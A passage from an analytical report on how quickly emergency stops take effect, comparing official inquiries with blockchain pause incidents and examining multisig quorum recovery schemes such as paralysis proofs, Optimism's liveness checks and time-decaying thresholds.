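| Google, 2012 | Restarting a password service | More than 2 hours | Combination stored in the failed service; misread card reader | Google's later guidance calls for emergency access that avoids the usual login service |
| Rogers, 2022 | Repairing routers | 2 hours 7 minutes to reach the operations centre; about 14 hours to find the cause | Access and staff phones on the failed network; several changes in one night | Separate management network; backup lines and phones from other companies |
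| Air traffic control, 2023 | Restoring flight-plan software | 95 minutes of travel; 4 hours 7 minutes before the supplier joined | Specialist at home; experts called one at a time | Software filter; recommended specialist cover that matches demand |
| San Bruno, 2010 | Closing gas valves | 95 minutes | Valves without remote control; no single commander; poor information on location | Recommended automatic or remote valves, one commander and drills |
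| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Stopping production on connected platforms | No single figure; first gas pipeline burst after about 20 minutes | Managers sought contact or instructions | 106 recommendations on offshore safety |

A larger rota can put someone closer to the machine, but it would help with few of the other obstacles. At Google, the extra person in California was useful because they had memorized the combination and didn't need the failed system to get it.

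The delays at Google, Rogers and NERL also include time that an emergency stop might not need. Engineers repairing a system have to find out what is wrong with it, which took most of the day at Rogers. Someone who only wants to halt a system can act without knowing the cause, provided they know which system to halt and how. So the 14 hours at Rogers are a poor estimate of how long a stop would take, and the two hours before anyone reached the operations centre are more relevant. San Bruno is in between, since PG&E needed to know where the pipe had burst but not why.

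### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it turned out. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* quotes Deborah Hersman, who chaired the NTSB, as saying, "It was not a question of if the pipe would fail, but when". There was good evidence for this, because the bad weld would have been visible when workers installed the pipe in 1956. Still, the pipe had held for 54 years, and nobody in the control room on the evening of the explosion knew about the weld.

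Remote valves would speed up the response to almost any rupture, so the case for them does not depend on hindsight. The criticism that NERL should have called its supplier sooner relies more on hindsight, because in mid-morning its engineers still had an untried remedy, a full restart, and could not have known that it would fail. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the CAA panel that it would have been unreasonable to expect NERL's engineers to find the cause or the solution alone. But a rule to call the supplier after an hour without progress, whatever the suspected cause, would not have required them to foresee anything.

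Official findings can also change. In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NERL discovered that the original 2018 version of its software would have set the problem flight plan aside for manual processing and kept running. A 2021 rewrite had removed the check that made this possible. The panel added the discovery in an addendum and kept its conclusions. The discovery did not affect the timings of the calls and the journey, but it showed that the explanation of the emergency had been incomplete for ten months.

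A larger problem is that inquiries follow disasters, and these five cases are an even narrower selection, chosen because each involved a delay of this kind.

A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that an unreachable person delays the response in 5% of all emergencies, and that those emergencies are ten times as likely as the others to lead to an inquiry, because they end worse. The share of inquiries that involve an unreachable person is then

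$$\frac{0.05 \times 10}{0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.34.$$

Someone who read only the inquiries would conclude that a third of emergencies go this way, about seven times the true rate.

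## How long emergency pauses take on blockchains

Blockchains provide many more examples of emergencies than official inquiries do, but with less detail about each. The teams behind financial programs on blockchains, known as protocols, often keep the power to pause them. Thieves attack so often that the teams regularly use this power, leaving a public record of when events happened.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) used this record to measure emergency responses. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026, with combined losses of almost $79 billion. Most of the losses came from ten collapses, such as the failure of the exchange FTX, that no pause could have prevented. Another 94 incidents, including scams and phishing, offered no workable chance to intervene. In the remaining 601, with losses of $9.6 billion, attackers exploited a technical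 weakness and an emergency power could have helped. Someone used such a power in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon verified the details of 52.

### Half an hour for signers, days for votes

The 52 cases fall into three groups according to who could order the intervention.

| Who decides | Cases | Median time to containment | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed set of signers | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
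| A delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or community-wide decision | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

A council has a limited mandate and must account for its actions, but it usually acts through a multisig too. So the first two rows differ more in who the keyholders are than in how they sign.

Pause time runs from the detection of an attack until the pause, freeze or halt takes effect. It therefore excludes the six days that passed before anyone detected the March 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving currency between blockchains.

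The measured time is also longer than the time to quorum, because it includes deciding that an alert is real and preparing the transaction. The median of 30 minutes from detection to pause is consistent with the earlier assumption of half an hour per keyholder but doesn't confirm it, because the 38 groups used different thresholds. At least one response that Elem and Talmon list under fixed signers was an automatic pause.

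Response times also vary widely around the typical figure. When Elem and Talmon sort the same cases by how much each one stopped, the median is 90 minutes for freezes of single accounts or features and 114 minutes for pauses of whole protocols or networks. Signers handled almost three quarters of all the cases, so these medians are hard to reconcile with the 30-minute figure unless many signer groups took well over an hour.

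### What delay costs in Elem and Talmon's model

The paper also gives a formula for deciding who should hold the power to stop a protocol. With shorter symbols, the expected cost of a design m is

$$\text{Cost}(m) = C(m) + \sum_h P(h)\,\big(T(m)\,D(h) + B(m)\big).$$

C(m) is the standing cost of centralisation, the value a protocol loses because users know that somebody can override it, even if nobody ever does. The sum runs over kinds of emergency h, each with probability P(h). T(m) is the time to containment and D(h) is the damage per unit of time, so their product is the loss before the stop takes effect. B(m) is the disruption to users not involved in the attack. Elem and Talmon treat B(m) as a single shock because, they argue, extending a pause from one hour to three does not triple the disruption.

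Suppose a protocol has a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs $200,000 a minute. A group of signers would stop it in 30 minutes and a council in 75. The council's extra 45 minutes would add $450,000 a year in expected losses (0.05 × 45 × $200,000). If the two cause equal disruption, the council is the better choice only when users' greater trust in it is worth more than $450,000 a year.

Elem and Talmon estimate the cost of that trust by multiplying the protocol's market value by a discount, then adjusting the result for the tone of online discussion, which a word-scoring program rates from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.028, which changes the cost by less than 3%. They describe the cost terms as "structured thinking tools" that a designer cannot estimate with much confidence.

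Treating T(m) as a fixed number is a bigger problem for a group that might miss its quorum. If the time varies, the expected loss depends on the mean time, but the paper reports medians. Suppose nine pauses out of ten take 30 minutes and the tenth takes 50 hours because a signer is away. The median is 30 minutes, but the mean is almost five and a half hours. If there is any chance that the group never reaches a quorum, the mean is infinite.

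The formula also assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate until someone stops it. Many thefts take most of the money in the first few minutes or in a single transaction, so further delay adds little to the loss. In those cases, a council that needs 75 minutes to act may do no worse than signers who need 30.

Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the $9.6 billion, so a team's response to a rare, enormous theft matters far more than its response to a typical one. (Elem and Talmon say that the losses follow a power law and cite a goodness-of-fit test with p below 0.001. In the usual form of that test, such a low value counts against the fit, but the concentration of losses is plain either way.)

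### Why slower groups appear more successful

Votes are by far the slowest method and have the highest success rate, which seems to favour delay, but their 87.8% is the average of only five scores. These are 100% each for the DAO fork of 2016, a later fork of Gnosis Chain and an emergency vote at the lending protocol MakerDAO, 73% for a recovery on the Sui blockchain, and 66% for a blocklist on VeChain.

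Elem and Talmon argue that these cases are fundamentally different from the ones signers handle. On Sui, the validators, who operate the computers that run the network, first froze $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the thief's two addresses. A later vote authorised the recovery of the frozen money. On Gnosis Chain, a freeze also came before the fork. The votes succeeded partly because a faster response had already contained the theft.

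The April 2026 theft from the protocol KelpDAO shows that a late intervention can still recover money. According to OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack*, KelpDAO detected the attack and blocked further activity within the hour, but about $292 million had already been stolen. Miller (2026) reports in *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* that two days after the theft, the council overseeing the Arbitrum network could still reach and freeze $71 million of the stolen money.

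Councils also protected larger sums, averaging about $98 million across nine cases ($880 million in total), compared with about $14 million across the signers' 38. A protocol with that much at stake may have better monitoring and more experienced people, which would help whoever held the keys.

There are too few cases for fine comparisons. Even if the nine council cases were a random sample, there would be a 4% chance that the true median lay outside the range from the second-fastest to the second-slowest. If the five votes were a random sample, there would be a 6% chance that their true median lay outside the entire observed range.

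The 52 cases aren't a random sample, though. Elem and Talmon chose them because good records existed, and a team that documents its response well may also be better organised. Interventions of any kind were more common in large thefts. The 130 cases make up 22% of the incidents where a power could have helped but 78% of the losses.

In the other 471 incidents, nobody used an emergency power. Some protocols had none, including Euler, a lending protocol from which thieves took $197 million in 2023. At others, the team may have noticed too late, or the signers may have failed to assemble. The medians cover only groups that managed to act, because a group that never reaches a quorum has no pause time to record. If 100 groups try to pause and 30 never succeed, the median of the recorded times is roughly the 35th-fastest group's time, whereas the median for all 100 is roughly the 50th-fastest group's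 time.

*Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, reports a success rate of 10.9% in 2024 and 82.5% in 2025, and attributes the rise to rapid professionalisation. But there were few cases and their losses were very unequal, so the rise may owe as much to which thefts happened each year as to better teams.

### Resolv: four signatures on a Sunday morning

Resolv issued USR, a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. On 22 March 2026, an attacker who had broken into Resolv's cloud systems used the key that approved new coins to create 80 million USR with almost nothing backing them, and took about $25 million. OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) reports that creating coins required one key, while pausing the protocol required all four signatures.

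According to Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*, Resolv's postmortem gives the times of both large mints and of the pause. Other accounts provide many of the other details.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:21 | Attacker creates 50 million USR |
| about 02:36 | Another protocol, Inverse Finance, has paused its own market in USR-backed loans |
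| 02:38 | USR falls to 2.5 cents on one exchange |
| 02:46 | Re7 Labs, an outside investment manager, detects the attack and warns its partners |
| 03:41 | Attacker creates another 30 million USR |
| about 04:15 | Resolv submits the pause for signature (estimated) |
| 05:16 | The pause takes effect |
| 05:30 | Resolv cuts off the attacker's access to its cloud systems |

The pause took effect 2 hours and 54 minutes after the first coins appeared. *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) estimates that gathering the four signatures took about an hour of that time, which puts the submission at about 04:15.

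An hour is close to what the time-to-quorum formula predicts. If four keyholders take 30 minutes each on average and all four must sign, the average wait is 62.5 minutes. The average would fall to 17.5 minutes if any two signatures were enough, and to 7.5 minutes if any one were enough. This is a single case, but it suggests that half an hour per keyholder is a reasonable guess for a small team in the middle of the night.

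Even if all four keyholders had signed instantly, the pause would have come at about 04:15, after both issues of coins, so the slow signatures were a smaller part of the problem than headlines implied. *The Resolv USR Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) reports that the price hit its low 17 minutes into the attack, so later sales brought in much less per coin. The extra hour mainly left the attacker free to create more coins. The attacker was still active in Resolv's systems at 05:15, one minute before the pause.

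Almost two hours passed before anyone submitted the pause. Accounts disagree about when Resolv noticed the attack. Live Bitcoin News says Resolv's monitoring caught the first transaction in real time, while Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) says detection took about an hour. The team then worked out how the attacker had got in and halted its internal services before it paused the contracts. It needed to investigate to remove the attacker, but not to pause the contracts.

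The measured response time depends considerably on the starting point. The response took 174 minutes from the first theft. Elem and Talmon measure from detection, which gives about 115 minutes if detection came an hour into the attack, or 150 minutes if Re7's warning counts as detection. Gathering the signatures took about 60 minutes.

Inverse Finance responded faster that night, with its risk group pausing the market within 15 minutes of the first theft, according to c4lvin. That market had about $10 million in outstanding loans, and the protocol ended up with only about $340,000 in bad debt. Its task was easier, though, because it could close one market without investigating a break-in.

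### Radiant: a pause that came in 22 seconds and failed

Elem and Talmon say the attack on Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, began at 15:46 UTC on 16 October 2024 and was contained at 17:40, 114 minutes later. Their start time appears to be wrong. Hacken's *Radiant’s Automated Incident Response Was Not Ready for Access Control Attack* puts the first theft at 17:09:18, citing the transaction, and The Block's *Radiant Capital appears to suffer $51 million exploit on its BNB Chain* also gives about 17:09. If the attack began then, containment took about 31 minutes.

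The difference could affect the paper's median for pauses of whole protocols or networks, which is also 114 minutes. The match may be a coincidence, but if Radiant is the middle case, correcting its start time would lower the median.

Radiant ran on several blockchains, and the first theft emptied its pools on Arbitrum in a single transaction. Software was set to pause the other pools if that happened. It paused the Ethereum pool after 17 seconds and the BNB Chain pool after 22. Eighty seconds later, the attackers still took $18 million from the paused BNB Chain pool.

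The attackers could do this because they already had valid signatures from Radiant's keyholders. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the multisig required signatures from 3 of 11 keyholders. Malware on at least three developers' computers had displayed harmless transactions while the developers signed different ones, which gave the attackers control of the contracts. A pause makes a contract's current code block withdrawals, but whoever controls the contract can replace that code. The stop order at Parity also depended on a program that someone else could change.

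Removing the compromised keyholders from the multisig would have protected the money on BNB Chain, according to Hacken, which sells software that does this automatically. Radiant removed them 4 hours and 27 minutes after the first theft, though Elem and Talmon report that the removal was complete by 22:10, about half an hour later. Even a very fast team would have struggled to remove them in time, because the attackers moved from one blockchain to the next in only 102 seconds.

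CryptoSlate reports that Radiant later changed its rule to 4-of-7. If a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each key, the change cuts the chance of obtaining enough of them from 1.5% to 0.02%. But if only half the keyholders can be expected to answer, the chance of a quorum falls from 97% to 50%. Under the half-hour assumption, the average time to quorum rises from 9 minutes to 23. The real gain in safety is smaller than calculated, because a single malware campaign reached several keyholders, so their risks were not independent.

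### Balancer: a power that had expired

Balancer is an exchange that runs as a set of contracts, each holding a pool of currencies for people to trade. Attackers began exploiting a rounding error in some of its pools on 3 November 2025, at about 07:40 UTC (OpenZeppelin, 2025). Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) reports that they took more than $100 million across nine blockchains.

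Balancer designed its second-generation pools so that they could be paused only during a fixed period, after which nobody could interfere with customers' money. When Balancer was hacked, that period was still running in the newer pools. Rekt News' *Balancer* says that automatic controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert and that every newer pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. Many of the older pools could no longer be paused because they were "outside the pause window", according to a Balancer statement quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025).

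The contracts here were following the rule Balancer had given them. No key was missing, no keyholder was unreachable, and the pause function had not broken. A median response time cannot reflect this failure because the older pools were never paused.

Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after a protocol passes security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that its code is correct or a long period in which paid bug-hunters find nothing critical. A proof might have exposed the rounding error. The second milestone is less reassuring, because Balancer's code had been in use for years and several teams of auditors had examined it, so by a similar standard the older pools would have looked safe enough for their pause power to expire.

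The same theft set off responses by several other groups, which makes for a fairer comparison of speed than unrelated incidents do.

| Response | Who acted | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause of Balancer's newer pools | Automatic controls | about 21 minutes after the first alert |
| Freeze of the suspected attacker's accounts on Sonic | The company behind the network | within 2 hours |
| Halt of the whole Berachain network | Validators | about 2 hours after the attack began |
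| Recovery of $9.4 million on Gnosis Chain | Community-approved hard fork | about a month |

The order matches Elem and Talmon's ranking, although the tasks differ. Even a fast freeze may not protect the funds. Sonic's freeze blocked transfers from the frozen accounts, but the attacker had a signed permission that let another address move the money, and 78.5% of the funds were lost.

StakeWise, which was also affected by the theft, recovered $20.7 million using an emergency multisig with seven members. It then started a vote to give up the power it had just used, because users trust a protocol more when nobody can override it. Balancer had let its own power expire for much the same reason.

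### When hundreds of operators have to agree

Validators usually vote in proportion to their stake, the currency they have locked up as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Many networks add a new block only when validators with more than two thirds of the stake approve it. Validators with just over a third of the stake can therefore halt the network by withholding their votes, but restarting it takes at least two thirds.

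Solana, a large network with validators on several continents, has had to restart after software faults and overloads. Before it can resume, its validators have to agree on the last valid block, install any corrected software and wait until validators holding 80% of the stake are back online. The process took about 17 hours in September 2021, almost 19 hours in February 2023 and about 5 hours in February 2024.

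Engineers spent part of those hours finding the fault and writing a fix, so the totals overstate how long the validators needed to coordinate. Still, under the 80% rule, validators with just over a fifth of the stake can delay everyone else by being asleep or installing the wrong version. An emergency stop that required 80% of a worldwide group would face the same problem, but the system would keep running during the delay, whereas Solana had already stopped.

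A deliberate halt can be quicker, but it may still let some of the money escape. In September 2026 an attacker bought enough voting tokens to take control of two applications on Neutron, a network closely linked to another called the Cosmos Hub. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that the applications held $9.5 million, and that the attacker moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before validators paused the Cosmos Hub. The Hub then stayed paused for about 24 hours, which kept any more money from leaving. Most of that time therefore went to recovery, as the validators agreed to move much of the attacker's currency into a multisig.

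### Response targets and lower thresholds for short freezes

Some protocols now set a target response time and design their approval rules around it. In March 2024, the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a "kill switch" that lets one person stop its markets if they receive false prices, with a target of halting them within 5 to 15 minutes. Elem and Talmon note that Liqwid also has a group of guardians whose pauses need four signatures.

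After the Resolv theft, the research group YieldsAndMore proposed something similar for emergency pauses in general. Under its plan, which c4lvin describes, one signature would be enough to pause a protocol, and as many team members as possible would be able to sign. If ten keyholders each take half an hour on average to respond, the first would respond in about three minutes. But if a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, the thief has a 40% chance of obtaining at least one. That risk may be acceptable if the keys can only pause the protocol and another group can quickly reverse a false pause.

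Resolv is developing automatic pauses linked to its monitoring. These remove the wait for signatures, but Radiant's 22-second pause shows that they still depend on the right people controlling the contract.

Spare signers matter more than the total number of signers. Resolv had none because its 4-of-4 rule required every keyholder to sign, so the slowest one always determined how long a pause took. Spreading the four keyholders across time zones could have made this worse. The attack began at 03:21 in Berlin, 10:21 in Singapore and 22:21 on Saturday in New York, so a group with members in all three cities would still have had to wake whoever was in Berlin.

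ZKsync, a network built on top of Ethereum, requires more approvals for a longer freeze. Under the rules it introduced in 2024, any three of the twelve members of its security council can freeze the network for 12 hours, but a seven-day freeze needs nine.

| Rule | Longest freeze | Chance of a quorum if half the members answer | Average time to quorum | Chance that a thief has enough keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
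| 3-of-12 | 12 hours | 98% | 8 minutes | 2% |
| 9-of-12 | 7 days | 7% | 38 minutes | less than one in a billion |

As before, the times assume half an hour per member, and the last column assumes a 5% risk for each key. A thief is much more likely to be able to trigger the short freeze, but the harm is limited to 12 hours unless the thief can repeat it. In a real emergency, three members can stop the network within minutes, and 12 hours is long enough for the others to wake up, review the evidence and decide whether to extend the freeze.

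## Technical ways to restore a quorum after keys are lost

A group that can still reach a quorum can vote to replace a lost key. Once it has lost too many keys to reach a quorum, it can't, because replacing a key takes as many signatures as any other action. Only a recovery method that the group set up beforehand can help then.

Any method of restoring a quorum has to let fewer people act than the rule normally requires, because the others are presumed gone. A thief or a dishonest keyholder can therefore try to make another keyholder appear to be gone. Most designs guard against this by imposing a waiting period.

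### Restoring a secret or restoring control

The broadest survey of these methods is the August 2026 review by Becerra Sanchez and colleagues. They searched four research databases and screened the 13,637 results down to 129 papers. Following citations in both directions raised the total to 312. Of these, 194 met the quality threshold, and 118 of those dated from 2016 or later. The review kept the 77 that described a recovery mechanism in enough detail to compare and had a clear use in finance. A language model suggested which titles and abstracts to keep, and the researchers checked every suggestion.

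The review distinguishes restoring a secret from restoring control. Restoring a secret is like cutting a new copy of a lost door key, and restoring control is like changing the lock. Of the 77 systems, 38 rebuild the old secret, 16 give authority to a new key or owner, and another 16 do some of both. (The other seven extract keys for forensic purposes or only analyse requirements.)

The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a missing key was lost or stolen. If the group rebuilds the same key, a thief with a copy can still use it. Changing the lock shuts the thief out, but someone has to decide who gets the new key, and an attacker can try to influence the decision. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that many papers explain how to recover access but not what to do next, such as whether to replace the recovered key.

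### Paralysis proofs

A keyholder can prove that she still has her key by signing a fresh message. Proving that she has lost it is harder, because her silence may only mean that the other keyholders have cut off her connection. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by using a public blockchain both to send her a challenge and to receive her answer. If she does not answer within a fixed period, her silence counts as proof that she is unavailable, and the group's rule changes to exclude her. A group could then use a 3-of-3 rule, like the one that blocked the IACR's election, and drop to two signatures only if a keyholder fails to answer.

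On Ethereum, a 156-line contract can run the whole procedure. Bitcoin can't run programs of that kind, so Zhang and colleagues add trusted hardware called an enclave, a protected area of a processor that holds a key even the computer's owner can't read. The procedure has five steps.

1. The group moves its money to an address that accepts either signatures from all the keyholders or a single signature from the enclave.
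2. When one keyholder seems to have disappeared, another asks the enclave for two signed transactions.
3. The first transaction creates a "life signal", a tiny sum that the accused keyholder can spend immediately. The enclave's side can spend it only after 144 more blocks, or about 24 hours.
4. If the accused keyholder still has her key, she spends the life signal and keeps her place.
5. If she has not spent it after 144 blocks, the second transaction becomes valid. It spends the life signal and moves the group's money to an address that no longer needs her signature.

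The second transaction has to include the life signal, so it can never take effect once she has spent it.

Zhang and colleagues explain that having the enclave message her and wait a day for the reply would fail. The enclave runs on a computer that may belong to one of her accusers, who controls all its messages and could hold back her reply. The enclave also has no reliable clock, so the accuser could show it a false copy of the blockchain in which she never answered. In the published design, the Bitcoin network measures the time and receives the reply, so the enclave needs neither a clock nor a view of the blockchain. To fake her silence, an attacker would have to produce 144 blocks in secret faster than the rest of the network.

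An attacker can still try to keep the accused keyholder off the Bitcoin network for a day, or accuse her during a long journey. The design assumes that every keyholder can get a message onto the blockchain within a known time. A keyholder whose home connection is jammed could use another, but someone in police custody, like Multichain's chief executive, could not. A false accusation also costs about as much in fees as an answer, so an accuser can keep making them until the keyholder fails to answer one.

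The hardware creates a separate risk, because anyone who extracts the enclave's key can take all the money. Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with a 3-of-4 rule. The enclave would hold only the fourth key and release it after a paralysis proof, so a thief who stole that key would still need two more.

They also propose a version for broken programs like the one behind the Parity wallets. A contract would carry a fixed set of tests, and anyone who showed that its code had failed one could switch it to a simpler recovery contract. This works only if the tests catch the fault and the recovery contract does not depend on the same broken part.

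### Optimism's liveness checks

Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that signs upgrades and responds to emergencies. Ten of its 13 members have to sign, according to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026). Optimism has designed two quite different ways to check that such a group can still act.

The original version, in Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions*, checked members individually. A program recorded when each member last signed a transaction, and members with nothing to sign could check in directly. Once a member had been silent for longer than a set interval, anyone could remove them without the other members' signatures. The threshold then became 75% of the remaining members, rounded up. If membership fell below a set minimum, control passed to a fallback chosen in advance.

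Suppose four of the 13 members lost their keys. The other nine could not produce ten signatures, but once the four were removed, the rule would be 7-of-9, provided the minimum membership was no higher than nine. However, according to notes from the OP Security Council, one completed check reset every participant's remaining time to more than 90 days, so a member who lost a key soon afterwards would probably have kept their place for about three months before being removed.

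Zhang and colleagues' rules would require all nine remaining members to sign rather than allow 7-of-9, under which seven members can overrule two who still have their keys. This protects every remaining member's veto but leaves no spare signers, so the next absence blocks the group again. Optimism's formula, which gives 7-of-9, is more useful for an emergency stop, although a thief then needs seven keys instead of ten.

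Checks on individual members can also remove the wrong people. The specification for Optimism's *liveness guard* warns that if active members can't show that they are active, they could be removed by mistake and the group could lose its funds. The guard also ignored signatures beyond the required number, so when ten were required, an eleventh signer got no credit for signing.

Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning this approach. Regular check-ins were a nuisance, especially for backup signers who rarely act, and hostile members could keep checking in while refusing to sign anything the group needed.

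The current specification, Optimism's *Safer Safes*, tests the whole group instead. A fallback owner, usually a better-protected multisig, challenges the group to show that it can still act. The group cancels the challenge by executing a simple transaction, which requires a quorum. If it doesn't respond within a period it chose in advance, the fallback owner can become the sole owner and appoint new keyholders. The group can still cancel the challenge after the deadline if the fallback owner has not yet taken over.

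This also offers some protection against hostile signers, because honest ones can refuse to answer the challenge and let the fallback owner step in. It works for a 5-of-7 group, where three hostile signers can block the group but are too few to answer the challenge. Optimism gives 4-of-7 as an example of a rule that benefits, but when nobody else is missing, blocking a 4-of-7 group takes four hostile signers, who can answer the challenge themselves.

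The fallback owner creates a new danger, because anyone who gains control of it can issue a challenge when the group is least able to answer. Optimism assumes that the fallback owner is honest and better protected than the group, but acknowledges that the last fallback in a chain cannot have a stronger one behind it. It suggests that two well-guarded groups with separate members could back each other up.

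A takeover also removes the group's transaction controls, so an order that the previous keyholders signed and then cancelled may become valid again. The new owner has to invalidate those signatures first.

### Thresholds that fall after long silence

A time lock can lower the threshold without anyone having to accuse a missing keyholder. Bitcoin Design's *Time-based recovery* describes a wallet that normally requires two of three keys, but lets any one key spend money that has not moved for six months. A group that still has two keys can keep the two-key rule in force by sending the money to itself before the six months are up, which restarts the clock. A group that has lost two keys must wait until the six months have passed, and can then spend the money with the remaining key.

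A time lock can also let new people sign. In an example from Liana, a Bitcoin wallet, the owner can always spend, any two of three relatives can spend after a year of inactivity, and an outside party can spend three months after that. Poinsot (2023) describes an organisation whose 3-of-5 rule becomes 3-of-6 after a year, when a notary's key becomes usable, and 2-of-6 three months later. If three of the five members had lost their keys, the other two would have to wait a year for the notary's help.

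The risk is that a thief can also wait for the threshold to fall. Someone who has stolen one of Bitcoin Design's three keys can't use it unless the owners forget to move their money for six months. In Poinsot's example, if a thief has a 5% chance of holding each key, the chance of holding enough keys to take the money rises from 0.12% under 3-of-5 to 3.3% under 2-of-6. That added risk may still be worth accepting to make the money recoverable, which is consistent with the earlier analysis of falling thresholds.

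Bitcoin Design's *custom spending conditions* explains that Bitcoin's inactivity locks can last at most 65,535 blocks, or about 455 days, and that owners have to choose the conditions when they create the wallet. A lock tied to a fixed date can last longer. The wallet in mjdietzx's *tests* (2026) starts as 4-of-4 and requires one fewer signature at each of Bitcoin's next three "halvings", which come roughly every four years. But the requirement drops whether or not anyone has lost a key, unless the owners first move the money to a new wallet.

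An Ethereum contract can let any single keyholder postpone the date when the threshold drops, as the post *Is there a good standard for time-decaying multisigs?* proposes for a 2-of-3 wallet. Owners can then easily keep the higher threshold, but a thief with one key could also postpone the date forever and prevent recovery. Bitcoin Design's wallet avoids this problem by requiring the normal quorum to restart the countdown.

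Falling thresholds can also override keyholders who deliberately refuse to sign. Smart Vaults' *Decaying Multisig* describes a board of directors that normally needs 67% of its members to agree but eventually needs only 51%, so that a minority can't block it permanently. A narrow majority can therefore overrule the others by waiting.

### A recovery party that stays offline

*Threshold ECDSA with an Offline Recovery Party* describes a 2-of-3 arrangement in which the third party, such as a bank, helps sign only after a loss. The bank publishes an encryption key and can then go offline. The two keyholders jointly create a signing key, then encrypt and store the numbers the bank would need to compute its share. If one keyholder can no longer sign, the other sends the encrypted numbers to the bank, which decrypts them, computes its share and helps produce an ordinary signature.

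The protocol has no compulsory delay. The wait lasts only as long as it takes to reach the bank and convince it that the request is genuine, so this could be the fastest of the four mechanisms. It could also be the easiest to exploit by deception. A thief with one key has to persuade the bank that the other keyholder has gone, and a bank that promises an answer within minutes has little time to check.

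The backup may also be useless. In the basic protocol, a keyholder can't tell whether the numbers the other keyholder encrypted for the bank are correct. The security proof relies on this when it replaces one of those numbers with a random value. Only a trial recovery with the bank would show that the backup works. StakeHound said Coincover could not at first make this kind of check.

A successful recovery does not replace the missing share, so the group still has only one working share and the bank's help. It should therefore use the first signature it recovers to move its money to a new key.

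| Method | Wait before it helps | How someone could abuse it | Effect on a keyholder who was only away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paralysis proof | 24 hours in Zhang and colleagues' test | Accuse someone who can't reply | Loses their place |
| Optimism's individual checks | Roughly three months of silence | Keep checking in but block everything else | Loses their place |
| Optimism's group challenge | A period that the group chooses | Take over the fallback owner and challenge an absent group | Everyone may lose control |
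| Falling threshold | Six months or more in the examples above | Keep a stolen key until the threshold falls | Keeps their key, but others can act without them |
| Offline recovery party | As long as it takes to reach and convince the party | Deceive the party | Keeps their share |

### Abuse and the lack of evidence from users

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that better liveness tends to open new paths for abuse, and these weaknesses fit that pattern. Descriptions of possible attackers mention collusion for 22 of the 77 systems they reviewed and coercion for eight. They consider the coercion figure a minimum because few papers analyse coercion formally.

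Of the review's three user studies, the one closest to a real quorum had 18 participants. Each gave five physical key shares to people they trusted and later tried to collect enough to meet a 3-of-5 threshold. The method was practical, but gathering the shares could take days or weeks.

In another study, 20 experienced wallet users all recovered a key by remembering pictures and locations they had chosen a month earlier, taking an average of 2.56 minutes. The contrast with the share-collecting study suggests that finding other people takes far longer than the technical steps, although the tasks were quite different. In the third study, 27 people compared wallet designs. None of the three studies tested people dealing with a theft, a death or threats, and the share-collecting participants were students with nothing at stake.

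### Two lost keys and a traveller

Suppose an order to stop a system needs signatures from three of five keyholders, A to E. D and E have lost their keys. C is at sea until day 10 and has left her key at home. The system starts doing damage on day 0, and A and B sign the stop order within minutes. They need one more signature, so they challenge D and E under a version of the paralysis-proof procedure with a 14-day challenge period.

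D and E admit that their keys are gone, but the 14 days still have to pass. The contract accepts only a signature or continued silence, because an unsigned admission could come from an impostor. On day 10, C gets home and signs, and the system stops. The challenge plays no part in this because it still has four days to run.

If C stays away until day 21, the outcome depends on what happens to the threshold once D and E are out.

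| Rule for A, B and C after day 14 | C returns on day 10 | C returns on day 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | System stops on day 10 | System stops on day 21 |
| 2-of-3 | System stops on day 10 | System stops on day 14 |

Zhang and colleagues' rules lead to 3-of-3, because C still has her key and would otherwise lose her veto. A and B could get around this by also challenging C on day 0. She can't answer from the ship, so on day 14 she would lose her place and the other two could act alone. But a thief who had stolen A's and B's keys could do the same.

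Under Optimism's current design, the fallback owner would challenge the whole group on day 0. If the group's transactions take effect immediately, C's return on day 10 gives it the three signatures it needs to answer. But *Safer Safes* also offers a compulsory delay on ordinary transactions, so that owners can cancel fraudulent ones. The response period must be at least twice as long as the delay, so a 14-day period allows a delay of up to seven days. With a seven-day delay, an answer signed on day 10 would take effect on day 17, but the fallback owner could take over on day 14, even though three of the group's members had working keys.

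The same delay would hold up a stop order sent as an ordinary transaction, even if all five keyholders signed it at once. An emergency stop therefore needs a separate route without the delay.

A fourteen-day challenge period is useless if the system has to stop within fifteen minutes. Cutting it to fifteen minutes would not solve the problem, because anyone who was asleep or on a plane could lose their place. A safe challenge period has to be longer than an innocent absence, and an emergency may not leave that much time. Even Argent, a consumer wallet that Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe, waits 48 hours after a majority of its owner's chosen helpers approve a recovery.

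### Finding lost keys before an emergency

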